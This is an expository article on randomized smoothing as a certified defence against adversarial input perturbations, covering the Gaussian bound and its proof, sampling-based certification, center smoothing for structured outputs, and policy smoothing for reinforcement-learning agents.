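# Randomized smoothing for structured outputs and reinforcement learning

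## How randomized smoothing certifies a classifier

Randomized smoothing is a technique for making a machine-learning model provably resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise added, and takes the most common answer. A formula limits how far an attacker can shift the tally of answers by changing the input slightly. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. They later extended it to models that output boxes, segmentations, images or sets, and to agents that take a long series of actions. Nearly all of this work relies on one inequality about Gaussian noise, which is easiest to understand in the case of a classifier.

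### Attacks, defences and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the model's output wrong. Such changes are easy to find. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers typically use the same kind of gradient descent that trains the model, but adjust the input instead of the network. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) collects cases beyond image classification, in which attackers made speech recognisers output any phrase they liked, or made systems that reconstruct MRI scans miss details such as tumours.

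In adversarial training, developers use known attacks to generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the training set. The evidence for an empirical defence like this is that particular attacks failed against it, and a better attack may always be found. Cullen and colleagues describe one such cycle, in which adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, attackers moved to multi-step ones, defenders responded with defensive distillation, and attackers broke that too.

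A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer, however an attacker searches for one. Here the size is the perturbation's Euclidean (ℓ2) length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The input radius, ε, is the largest length the attacker may use. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change a single pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 grey levels each on the usual 0–255 scale.

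Exact certification methods determine whether a harmful perturbation exists for a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods, including randomized smoothing, may fail to certify an input even when it is not vulnerable. Unlike most competing methods, randomized smoothing requires only the ability to run the network, not access to its internals. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still describes this as its major practical advantage, since it allows certification even of models available only through an API.

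### The smoothed classifier and its bound

Take any classifier f, the base model. The smoothed model g answers an input x with the class that f is most likely to return when x carries Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + noise) = c), where noise ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each input coordinate, such as a pixel value, receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base model f may still be brittle, and deploying it without the noise gives no guarantee.

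Lécuyer and colleagues had proposed this construction before Cohen and colleagues took it up, with a guarantee from the mathematics of differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had then strengthened the guarantee. Both results understated how robust g is. Cohen and colleagues proved the tight version. It concerns any function h that gives each input a yes (1) or a no (0), for instance "does f label this image a cat?". Suppose h equals 1 with probability p when the noise has its centre at x. Now let an attacker move the centre by a perturbation of length ε. Then h still equals 1 with probability at least

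Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from this distribution falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, maps a probability back to z. Applying the bound means converting p to a z value with Φ⁻¹, subtracting ε/σ, and converting the result back to a probability with Φ.

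Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", and the attacker's perturbation has length ε = 0.5σ. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, and Φ(0.78) is, coincidentally, also about 0.78. At least 78% of the noisy copies of the attacked image therefore still get the label "cat". The smoothed model's answer is guaranteed to remain "cat" as long as this lower bound is above one half, which requires 1.28 − ε/σ to be positive. The certified radius, the largest input radius that the proof covers, is therefore σΦ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28σ, which is 0.64 when σ = 0.5.

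This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the remaining 10% all goes to a single rival class. If the runner-up's probability is at most some smaller value q, the radius grows to (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For q = 5%, the radius is about 1.46σ.

### Why the bound holds

Let δ be a perturbation of length ε. Noisy copies of the clean input follow a Gaussian distribution X centred at x, and noisy copies of the attacked input follow a Gaussian Y of the same width centred at x + δ. The only thing known about h is that it equals 1 with probability at least p under X. The method finds the function with this property that equals 1 least often under Y. That function's probability of equalling 1 under Y is a lower bound on h's, whatever the network, so the method can ignore how f works.

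We can treat h as a region of the input space, the set of points where the answer is yes. The region must have probability p under X, and the worst case is the region with the least probability under Y. At each point z, the ratio of the two densities, μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z), is the amount of Y-probability added per unit of X-probability. To build the worst-case region, we add the points with the lowest ratio first and stop when the region's probability under X reaches p. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other region with probability p under X has less probability under Y. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the lemma in 1933 for the statistical problem of deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

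To prove this, let S be the region filled in increasing order of the ratio of Y-probability to X-probability, and let t be the ratio at which the filling stopped. Any other region with at least as much X-probability leaves out some points of S and adds some points from outside it. The points it leaves out have at most t units of Y-probability per unit of X-probability, and the points it adds have more than t. Since it adds at least as much X-probability as it leaves out, its total Y-probability cannot be lower than that of S.

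It remains to find out what S looks like. For two Gaussians of equal width the ratio is

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp((2δᵀ(z − x) − ε²) / 2σ²).

This expression depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The ratio is low for points on the side away from the attack, so S is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

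Only the direction of δ matters now, and along it the noisy copies have standard deviation σ and a mean of 0 under X or ε under Y. For S to have probability p under X, its boundary must be at σΦ⁻¹(p). Relative to Y's mean, that boundary is at σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε, or Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ standard deviations. S therefore has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) under Y, which is the lower bound. By the mirror-image argument, an event with probability at most p under X has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ) under Y.

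The formula does not depend on the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution image stays recognisable under heavier noise than a low-resolution one, so σ and the radius can grow with resolution. This addresses the concern that a fixed radius means less as images get larger.

The bound is tight, meaning that nobody can improve it without knowing more about f than its class probabilities under noise. This is because the half-space is itself a possible classifier, and a perturbation just past the certified radius changes its answer. For some other base models, the bound is very pessimistic. Cohen and colleagues construct one on the number line that answers "no" in a band around zero and "yes" everywhere else. The band is just thin enough that "yes" narrowly wins the noisy vote at zero. Moving the input away from zero makes "yes" more likely, so the smoothed model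 answers "yes" everywhere. Yet the certified radius at zero can be arbitrarily small, because the formula depends only on the margin of the vote there.

### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

So far we have treated p as known, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They add random noise to the input many times, run the base model on each noisy copy, and count the answers. They give one procedure for predicting and another for certifying.

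To predict, the procedure runs the base model on n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most common classes. If the two classes could plausibly be equally likely under the noise, it abstains, returning no answer. A statistical test sets the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − α (the confidence level), the procedure either abstains or returns the true answer of g. This probability is over the random noise draws and does not depend on the attacker. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

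Certifying takes more samples, drawn in two batches. The first, with 100 samples in their experiments, is used only to guess the top class. The second, with 100,000, gives a lower confidence limit on that class's probability, using the Clopper-Pearson method for estimating a proportion. The batches are separate because the class that leads in a sample tends to be overrepresented in it. If the lower limit exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and a radius of σΦ⁻¹(lower limit); otherwise it abstains.

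Sampling uncertainty reduces the certified radius in the earlier example. Suppose 90% of the sampled copies are classified as "cat" and α = 0.001. With 10,000 copies, the lower limit is about 0.89, and the radius drops from 1.28σ to 1.23σ. With 100 copies, the lower limit is about 0.775, and the radius is only 0.76σ.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower limit is α^(1/n), which is less than 1. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the ceiling is about 3.8σ, and it rises very slowly with n. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues (2019), the classifier with σ = 0.5 was certifiably correct on 29% of images at radius 1.5 but on none at radius 2.0, which is above its ceiling of about 1.9. Raising σ to 1.0 lifts the ceiling, and 19% of images pass at radius 2.0, but accuracy without any attack falls from 57% to 44% because the base model has to classify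 noisier images. The best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%, with σ = 0.25. These older results are useful mainly for showing the trade-off between radius and accuracy.

The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier g with its exact probabilities, but a deployed system can only estimate g's prediction from a vote over random samples. An attacker who stays inside the radius cannot change g's prediction, but may be able to push the vote so close to a tie that the prediction procedure abstains most of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a margin over the others.

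A certificate is also not evidence that the classifier's answer is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Every input receives a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. Zargarbashi and colleagues report results for ordinary smoothing on ImageNet with 2,000 runs of the network per image and a radius of 0.14. About 70% of images received a certificate, but only about 56% had both a certificate and the correct label, so about one image in seven was certified with the wrong label. A certificate also doesn't show whether the input has already been attacked.

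### Any yes/no event will do

The derivation does not require h to output a class. Kumar and Goldstein state the bound for any function from inputs to {0, 1}, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines smoothing generally for such functions, with the Gaussian guarantee of Cohen and colleagues as one instance among several. Both the noise distribution and the measure of distance between the clean and attacked versions can vary.

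The extensions are possible because the bound applies to any yes/no event. A model that outputs a bounding box has no "top class", but "the box lies within a given distance of this reference box" is a yes/no event, and the bound limits how far an attacker can reduce its probability. "This pixel gets the label road" and "the predicted value is below 30" are also such events. The difficulty is mostly in choosing the events and turning statements about their probabilities into a useful guarantee. Scores can be handled more directly. If h returns a number between 0 and 1, the same inequality holds with h's average under noise in place of p. Cohen and colleagues credit this result to later work by Levine and co-authors and by Salman and co-authors.

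For an agent that acts over time, the natural event to certify is that the total reward exceeds a given threshold. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) certify this event in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They first prove an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, because an attacker can react to earlier noise.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment. At each time step, the agent receives a possibly incomplete observation of the environment's state and picks an action. It then collects a numerical reward, and the environment moves to its next state. The policy is the agent's rule for picking an action from an observation; a random policy assigns a probability to each action. An episode is one complete run of the task, the horizon H is its number of steps, and the return is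 its total reward. Many authors weight the reward at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

In Kumar and colleagues' version of the Atari game Pong, an observation is an 84 × 84 pixel greyscale image and an action moves the paddle. The game ends with the first goal, so the return is 1 if the agent scores and 0 if its opponent does. The attacker in this line of work alters the observation but not the state, so the agent sees a slightly wrong picture while the ball's actual position is unaffected. This harms the agent indirectly, when the wrong picture leads to a wrong action that changes the course of the game.

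Many agents choose actions using a Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) works with deep Q-networks, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a) for every available action. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate. This policy is much like an image classifier, with states in place of images and actions in place of classes, except that its scores are estimates of future reward and need not lie between 0 and 1.

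## Deciding what the certificate should promise

An image classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, so what its certificate should promise is mostly settled. The label must stay the same under any single perturbation of length at most ε. For an object detector or a game-playing agent, the certificate's designer must first choose which changes to the output count as harm and how to measure the size of an attack. Depending on these choices, two certificates with the same ε can make very different guarantees.

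### What counts as unchanged

For a model that reconstructs MRI scans, the certificate should bound the distance the output can move. A guarantee of an identical scan would nearly always fail, because almost any change to the input slightly alters some output pixel. Kumar and Goldstein prove a distance bound for center smoothing, which guarantees that no perturbation up to ε moves the output by more than some output radius. Classification is a special case. If the distance between two labels is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, an output radius below 1 means that the label stays the same.

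The distance measure determines which changes to the output a certificate allows. Suppose we use Euclidean distance on scans of 250 × 250 pixels. Brightening every pixel by 0.02 moves the scan by 0.02 × √62,500 = 5. Erasing a small tumour by changing 100 pixels by 0.5 each also moves it by 0.5 × √100 = 5. A certificate with output radius 5 therefore allows both changes, although only the erased tumour would matter to a radiologist.

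A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for instance as road or pedestrian. A certificate could promise that every label stays the same, but a single uncertain pixel at the edge of an object prevents that guarantee. A practical version certifies each pixel separately and abstains on the uncertain ones. The certificate could instead limit the share of pixels that change, but a 1% limit would still allow every pixel of a small pedestrian to change.

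For a model that predicts a number or the coordinates of a box, the certificate can give an interval that contains the prediction under attack. The interval need not be symmetric, so a prediction of 30 might have an interval from 28 to 41. Someone who worries only about overestimates needs only the upper end.

### The same actions, or enough reward

Wu and colleagues define two guarantees for agents. An action certificate gives a perturbation size below which the policy's action in a given state stays the same. A reward certificate gives a lower bound on the return of the whole episode.

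In a deterministic environment, guaranteeing that every action stays the same also guarantees the return, but this is a much stronger guarantee than most users need. Kumar and colleagues point out that when it fails at even one step, the certificate it implies for the return becomes vacuous or impractical to compute. In Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle goes while the ball is moving away. Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius in Pong rose as the ball approached the agent's paddle and was low when the ball had just started moving towards the opponent. So the steps that are hardest to certify are often ones where a different action would reduce the return only slightly.

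Continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, raise the same problem as the MRI scan, because a small change in the observation usually changes the action a little. Kumar and colleagues note that earlier action certificates do not apply to such tasks.

A certificate that puts a lower bound on the return allows harmless changes of action, but it guarantees nothing about any particular step. A delivery robot could stay above the bound and still occasionally hit a wall if the reward function penalizes collisions only lightly. Action certificates at the relevant states are the better choice when certain actions must never happen.

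Both guarantees differ from a guarantee about the agent's own estimates. Kumar and colleagues criticise an earlier certified defence by Lütjens and co-authors for essentially guaranteeing only that the network's Q-values stay stable. The actual return may be lower than these estimates.

### Mean, percentile or worst case

Returns vary between episodes because of the smoothing noise and often the environment, so a certificate has to give a lower bound on some summary of them. Suppose that under attack a policy gets a return of 10 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the other 5%. The mean return is 9.5, the median is 10 and the worst case is 0. A high lower bound on the mean or median can therefore hold even if the policy fails in 5% of episodes.

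Kumar and colleagues compute a lower bound on the expected return. Wu and colleagues compute lower bounds on the expected return, a chosen percentile of the return, and the worst-case return. They call their bound on the expected return too loose for practical use, but the looseness comes from a coarse estimate of how fast the mean can change under attack, so it is no reason to avoid means in general. Their worst-case bound is the strongest of these guarantees, but it assumes a deterministic environment and one given starting state. It also depends on sampling, so its confidence level is below 1.

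There are also floors between the mean and the worst case. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify the quantity

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

where R is the return and E denotes the average over episodes. For β close to 0, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a policy with erratic returns scores lower. With β = −0.5, the policy in the example scores about 5.75 instead of 9.5. As β becomes more negative, the score approaches the worst return, 0. Li and colleagues also found that training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified floor, even for the ordinary mean, until the policy became too cautious.

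These methods fix the attacker's budget and compute a lower bound on the agent's performance. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) instead fixes a target for the expected return and derives the total perturbation that the agent can withstand while still meeting it. This suits a user who has a performance requirement but no firm estimate of the attacker's budget.

### What the attacker may spend

In the setting of Wu and colleagues, the attacker may change every observation by up to ε. Kumar and colleagues give the attacker a total budget B for the episode. If δ₁, …, δ_H are the perturbations at the H steps, the attacker must satisfy

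√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_H‖²) ≤ B,

and may divide the budget among the steps in any way. A per-step cap describes an attacker who must keep each frame inconspicuous but can carry on indefinitely. A total budget describes one who saves effort for the moments that matter. Kumar and colleagues built an attack of this second kind to test their agents. It perturbs an observation only when, by the Q-function's estimate, the wrong action would cost enough.

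A per-step cap also limits the total budget. If every ‖δ_t‖ is at most ε, the sum of squares is at most Hε², so the total length is at most ε√H. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the total is at most 0.1. A guarantee for total budget B therefore covers every attacker whose per-step cap is at most B/√H.

In the reverse direction, a per-step guarantee at ε covers total budgets only up to ε, because an attacker with a total budget can spend all of it on one step. Over H = 100 steps, a total-budget guarantee at B = 0.1 gives a per-step guarantee at ε = 0.01. Converting that back gives only B = 0.01, so the round trip loses a factor of √H = 10.

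That factor makes long episodes hard to certify. The policy-smoothing bound has the same form as the classifier's, with B in place of ε. Suppose a smoothed agent succeeds in 90% of episodes with σ = 0.2, and the attacker may change each observation by 0.01. Over 100 steps, B is 0.1, or 0.5σ, and the agent is guaranteed to succeed in at least 78% of episodes. Over 2,500 steps, B is 0.5, or 2.5σ, and the guarantee falls to 11%. Raising σ compensates only as long as the agent can play with noisier observations.

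Kumar and colleagues obtained useful certificates for a single round of Pong but not for the full game, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals. They explain that the bound allows for environments where one perturbation affects all later rewards, whereas each round of Pong depends only loosely on the one before.

The same square root appears within a single image, with a cap on each pixel value in place of the cap on each step. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. If an attacker can change every value at once, a certified radius of 0.64 therefore covers changes of only up to 0.64/388 per value, or less than half a grey level. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this conversion and warn that a mismatch between the certified measure and the attacker's can create unfounded confidence. These certificates are also unlikely to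 cover rotated or shifted images, because a small rotation can change many pixels by a lot.

The guarantee should also specify whether it holds against an adaptive adversary, whose perturbations may depend on everything seen so far in the episode. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their expectation and percentile floors do not hold in this case. Their action certificates and worst-case floor still hold, as does the guarantee from policy smoothing.

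Finally, a certificate can hold for each input or only on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the full certificate with a test that takes less compute. They calibrate it so that, on average over future inputs, the chance of approving an input whose prediction an attack has flipped is at most 5%. On ImageNet, the test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing, but it needed only 51 runs of the network per image, about one-fortieth as many. The 5% limit does not apply to each class or group separately, so the mistakes could all be on one kind of image.

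### Stable and still wrong

A distance certificate limits how far an attack can move the output from the clean output, which may itself be wrong. Suppose a model misplaces the corner of a box by 40 pixels, and the certificate guarantees that no attack within the budget can move the predicted corner by more than 5 pixels. Under any such attack, the predicted corner is still between 35 and 45 pixels from the right place.

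If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the clean output lies within e of the truth, and an attack moves it by at most R, then the attacked output lies within e + R of the truth. The certificate provides R, but developers have to estimate e by testing the smoothed model on data with known answers. Action certificates have the same limitation, since a policy can reliably keep choosing the same bad action under attack.

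A floor on the return differs because it is not defined relative to the clean behaviour. An agent that loses every round of Pong is perfectly stable, but its certified floor is zero. Anyone relying on the floor still has to check that the reward measures what they care about and that the environment used for certification resembles the real one.

### Does certified robustness amount to security?

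In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Researchers usually present the certified radius as a distance within which no adversarial example exists. That reading assumes that the input is clean and its label correct, which a deployed system cannot know. An attacker who moves an image far enough may reach a point where the model gives the wrong label and certifies it with a large radius. Cullen and colleagues also fear that deployers who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections, and they call the result security theatre.

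Although a certificate cannot reveal an attack, it can show that an attack within the budget has not changed the answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues set out the reasoning. If the attacker moved the clean input by at most ε, then the clean input lies within ε of the input that the system received. A certificate computed at the received input with radius ε therefore covers the clean input too, and both get the same answer. The same holds for an output radius: the output that the user sees lies within that radius of the clean one. For a certified wrong label, either the model was wrong on the clean input already or the attacker exceeded the certified radius. (Some kinds of attack are not symmetric. If the attacker inserts words into a text, the certificate at the received text has to cover deletions.)

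Cullen and colleagues concede that predictions stay constant when the attacker keeps within the certified budget, so the dispute is about whether real attackers do. Their case on this point is strong. They note that current radii are often too small to exclude imperceptible perturbations, and that an attacker can choose a rotation instead. They add that published radii can help an attacker by showing where not to search, and they recommend restricting access to them. Publishing the radii makes attacks outside them easier to find but doesn't weaken the guarantee inside them. The prediction of security theatre is harder to assess because it concerns how people will behave, and the paper supports it mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where critics have described privacy guarantees turning into advertising.

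Errors in code are a more concrete worry. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a flaw in an earlier, unverified certifier that did not use smoothing. The program certified an input as robust for every ε when a toy network's two outputs were both exactly zero, even though that input lay on the decision boundary, where the slightest change can flip the answer.

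Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both defend certificates as a way to end the cycle of attacks and defences. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on Pong and Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the smoothed agents' certified lower bound on expected return was higher than the average return of undefended agents under one practical attack, once the attack budget was large enough. A better attack could reduce the undefended agents' return further, but could not push the smoothed agents' expected return below the bound. Attack tests can also miss differences between agents. Wu and colleagues found that training methods with the same results under attack sometimes had very different certified bounds. The objection about budgets still stands, so a certificate is most useful where something outside the model, such as the attacker's physical access, limits the size of the perturbation.

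### Matching the promise to a method

| Task | What stays true under attack | Attacker's budget | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one label | The label is the same | ε on one input | Ordinary randomized smoothing |
| Produce an image, a set or another structured output | The output stays within a proven distance | ε on one input | Center smoothing, by Kumar and Goldstein |
| Label every pixel | Each certified pixel keeps its label | ε on one input | Smoothing with a certificate or abstention for each pixel |
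| Predict a number or box coordinates | Each value stays inside an interval | ε on one input | Percentile smoothing |
| Act, with every action important | The action in a given state is the same | ε at that step | Action certificates, by Wu and colleagues |
| Act, with typical returns important | A chosen percentile of the return stays above a floor | ε at every step, non-adaptive attacker | Percentile bound, by Wu and colleagues |
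| Act from a known start in a deterministic environment | The worst-case return stays above a floor | ε at every step | Trajectory search, by Wu and colleagues |
| Act, with average returns important | The expected return stays above a floor | B over the episode | Policy smoothing, by Kumar and colleagues |
| Act, with erratic returns undesirable | A risk-adjusted return stays above a floor | B over the episode | Risk-sensitive bound, by Li and colleagues |

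## Certifying the whole output by distance

Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing computes an output radius for any model whose outputs have a suitable distance measure. It finds the region where the model's outputs for noisy copies of the input cluster, and returns the center of that region. Taking a vote among the outputs wouldn't work, because two noisy copies of the same MRI measurements, for example, almost never give identical scans.

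### The centre of the smallest ball

A ball of radius r around an output z is the set of all outputs within distance r of z. If the outputs are bounding boxes, for example, a ball is a set of boxes that all resemble one central box. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the base model's output with probability at least one half when Gaussian noise is added to the input x. If several balls tie for smallest, any of their centres will do.

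Averaging the noisy outputs would be simpler, but a few outliers can move the average a long way. Suppose a detector puts the left edge of a box at about 30 pixels in nine of ten noisy copies, but detects a different object in the tenth and puts the edge at 1,000. The mean is about 127, which matches neither object. The smallest ball holding half of the outputs is still centred near 30, however far away the tenth output is. To move the centre a long way, an attacker has to change about half of the noisy outputs.

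### Why the centre cannot move far

Let c be the smoothed output for the clean input x, and c′ the smoothed output for an attacked input x′ within ε of x. Suppose R is large enough that, for every such x′, the ball of radius R around c contains more than half of the noisy outputs at x′. Then c′ is at most 2R from c.

In the proof, the ball of radius R around c contains more than half of the probability mass of the noisy outputs at x′, by the choice of R. The ball that defines c′ contains at least half. These probabilities sum to more than 1, so the balls overlap and some output y lies in both.

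Let r′ be the radius of the ball around c′. It is no larger than R, because c′ has the smallest ball that holds half of these outputs, and the ball around c also holds half of them. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then gives

d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c′) ≤ R + r′ ≤ 2R.

To find R without searching for attacks, we apply the Gaussian bound to the yes/no event "the output lies within R of c". The event's probability at x′ stays above one half whenever its probability at x is above Φ(ε/σ). So R only has to be large enough that the ball of radius R around c contains slightly more than Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs at the clean input. That share is 84% for ε = σ and 98% for ε = 2σ.

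### Computing the smoothed output

Finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for a general distance measure, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Kumar and Goldstein approximate the ball by running the base model on n noisy copies of the input, computing the distance between every pair of outputs, and picking the output with the smallest median distance to the others. The smoothed model therefore returns an output that the base model produced, whereas an average of many images may be a blur that the base model would never generate.

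The approximation raises the bound from 2R to 3R. Suppose the best possible ball has radius r. Any two outputs inside it are within r of its centre, so they are at most 2r apart. A ball of radius 2r around any one of these outputs therefore covers all the others. This means the output with the smallest median distance needs a radius of at most 2r. In the proof, the ball around c′ may now have radius 2R, so the last line becomes R + 2R = 3R. For Euclidean distance, better algorithms can bring the factor close to 2 again.

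Because the procedure fitted the ball to one batch of samples, it then draws n fresh ones and counts how many fall inside. A slack parameter Δ allows for sampling error. If the ball around c′ holds at least ½ − Δ of the probability and the ball around c holds more than ½ + Δ, the two still add up to more than 1 and must overlap. The procedure abstains if the fresh share is below

½ − Δ + √(ln(2/α₁)/2n),

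where α₁ is the permitted probability of accepting a bad centre. With Kumar and Goldstein's usual settings, Δ = 0.05, α₁ = 0.005 and n = 10,000, the threshold is 46.7%. Abstentions should be rare, because a ball that holds half of one batch will hold about half of the next. This is true at attacked inputs as well, so an attacker has much less scope to force abstentions here than with a smoothed classifier, where a near-tie is enough.

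Comparing all pairs takes about 50 million distance computations when n = 10,000, and all the outputs have to stay in memory. For large images, Kumar and Goldstein draw about 30 candidate centres and compare each with a separate sample that they process in batches, which reduces the number of computations to about 300,000. The candidates only need to include one output from the best ball, and the chance that all 30 miss a ball holding half the probability is about one in a billion.

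### Reading off the output radius

To certify, the procedure draws m more noisy outputs and measures the distance of each from the smoothed output c. With the slack included, the ball around c has to hold a share

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ)

of the noisy outputs at the clean input. Since m samples give only an estimate of this share, the procedure uses the slightly higher quantile

q = p + √(ln(1/α₂)/2m).

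The estimate of R is the distance that a fraction q of the samples do not exceed, and the output radius is three times this distance. The added term comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of a sample can stray from the true one. The probability that this term is too small is α₂. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.005, the confidence level is 99%.

The required quantile climbs steeply with ε/σ. The table uses Δ = 0.05 and α₂ = 0.005.

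| ε/σ | Share p that the ball must hold | Quantile q, m = 10,000 | Quantile q, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.886 | 0.871 |
| 1.5 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.9995 | 0.985 |
| 2.5 | 0.996 | above 1, fails | 0.997 |

A sample has no quantile above 1, so with 10,000 samples certification fails once ε exceeds about 2.01σ. A million samples raise this limit to about 2.8σ. The limit is partly due to the inequality used, which covers every quantile at once although the procedure needs only one. An exact binomial calculation, like the one used for classifiers, would raise the limit to about 3.1σ with the same 10,000 samples.

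The output radius is much more sensitive to outliers than the centre is. At ε = 2σ and m = 10,000, R is roughly the fifth-largest of the 10,000 distances. Suppose a face detector finds no face in 10 of the 10,000 noisy copies. The smoothed box hardly changes, but those 10 outputs have no overlap with it, which is enough to make the certificate worthless. At ε = σ, more than 1,000 copies could fail without affecting R. Reaching this ratio without lowering ε requires doubling σ, however, and heavier noise causes more failures and spreads out the remaining boxes.

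The proof uses only the distances measured from the centre c, so a badly chosen c makes the output radius larger but leaves it valid.

### Which distances qualify

Two different outputs may have distance zero without harming the proof, and an asymmetric measure becomes usable if we take the larger of its two directions. The triangle inequality matters more, although Kumar and Goldstein show that a weaker version is enough:

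d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c)) for some constant γ.

Squared distances need this relaxed version of the triangle inequality. The points 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1 between neighbours but 4 from end to end, which violates the ordinary inequality because 4 > 1 + 1. The relaxed inequality holds with γ = 2, since 4 ≤ 2(1 + 1), and the same constant works for squared Euclidean distance in general.

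The constant γ enters the bound twice. Two outputs in a ball of radius r may be 2γr apart, so the ball around c′ may have radius 2γR. Joining c to c′ through the shared output multiplies the sum by γ again, which gives γ(R + 2γR). For γ = 2 this is 10R, compared with 3R for γ = 1. Taking the square root of the distance first would give a slightly smaller bound, because the root obeys the ordinary triangle inequality. The bound on the root is 3√R, and squaring it gives 9R.

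Kumar and Goldstein tried four distances:

- Jaccard distance compares sets. It is 1 minus the area of overlap divided by the area of the union, so it runs from 0 for identical boxes to 1 for boxes that do not touch. Sliding a box that is 100 pixels wide sideways by 11 pixels gives an overlap of 89/111, or 80%, and a Jaccard distance of 0.2. It satisfies the triangle inequality.
- LPIPS is a perceptual distance, designed to match human judgements of whether two images look alike. It feeds both images through a trained neural network and takes a weighted sum of the squared differences between the network's internal activations. The squares make γ = 2.
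- Total variation distance subtracts one image from the other and adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in the result.
- Angular distance is the angle between two vectors divided by π. It is an alternative to cosine distance, which behaves like a squared distance and so needs γ = 2.

Total variation distinguishes the two changes to the MRI scan that Euclidean distance did not. Uniform brightening has a total variation distance of 0, because neighbouring pixels change by the same amount. Erasing a 10 × 10 pixel tumour by changing each pixel by 0.5 gives a distance of 20, because each of the 40 neighbouring pairs along its border contributes 0.5. But total variation exaggerates fine-grained changes. Adding and subtracting 0.001 in a chequerboard pattern across a 250 × 250 pixel scan gives a distance of about 250, although nobody could see the change.

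In some tasks, the correct output should change with the input. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, consider a model that predicts trajectories from drone footage. When the drone rotates, the predicted path should rotate with the image, so they undo that specific rotation before comparing the outputs. An ordinary distance would count the correct response as a large error, while a distance that ignored all rotations would make a model that rotated its predictions at random look stable.

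Schuchardt and colleagues show that, with this comparison, if a model's output always rotates with its input, a certificate for small perturbations also covers those perturbations followed by any rotation. Center smoothing can preserve this rotation property. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian noise, so if rotating both outputs together also leaves the distance between them unchanged, the smallest ball and its centre rotate with the input.

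### Experiments on boxes and images

Kumar and Goldstein certified fifty random test examples in each setting and reported the median output radius. They also reported the smoothing error, the distance between the base and smoothed models' outputs on the same clean input. Each example took one to three minutes on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

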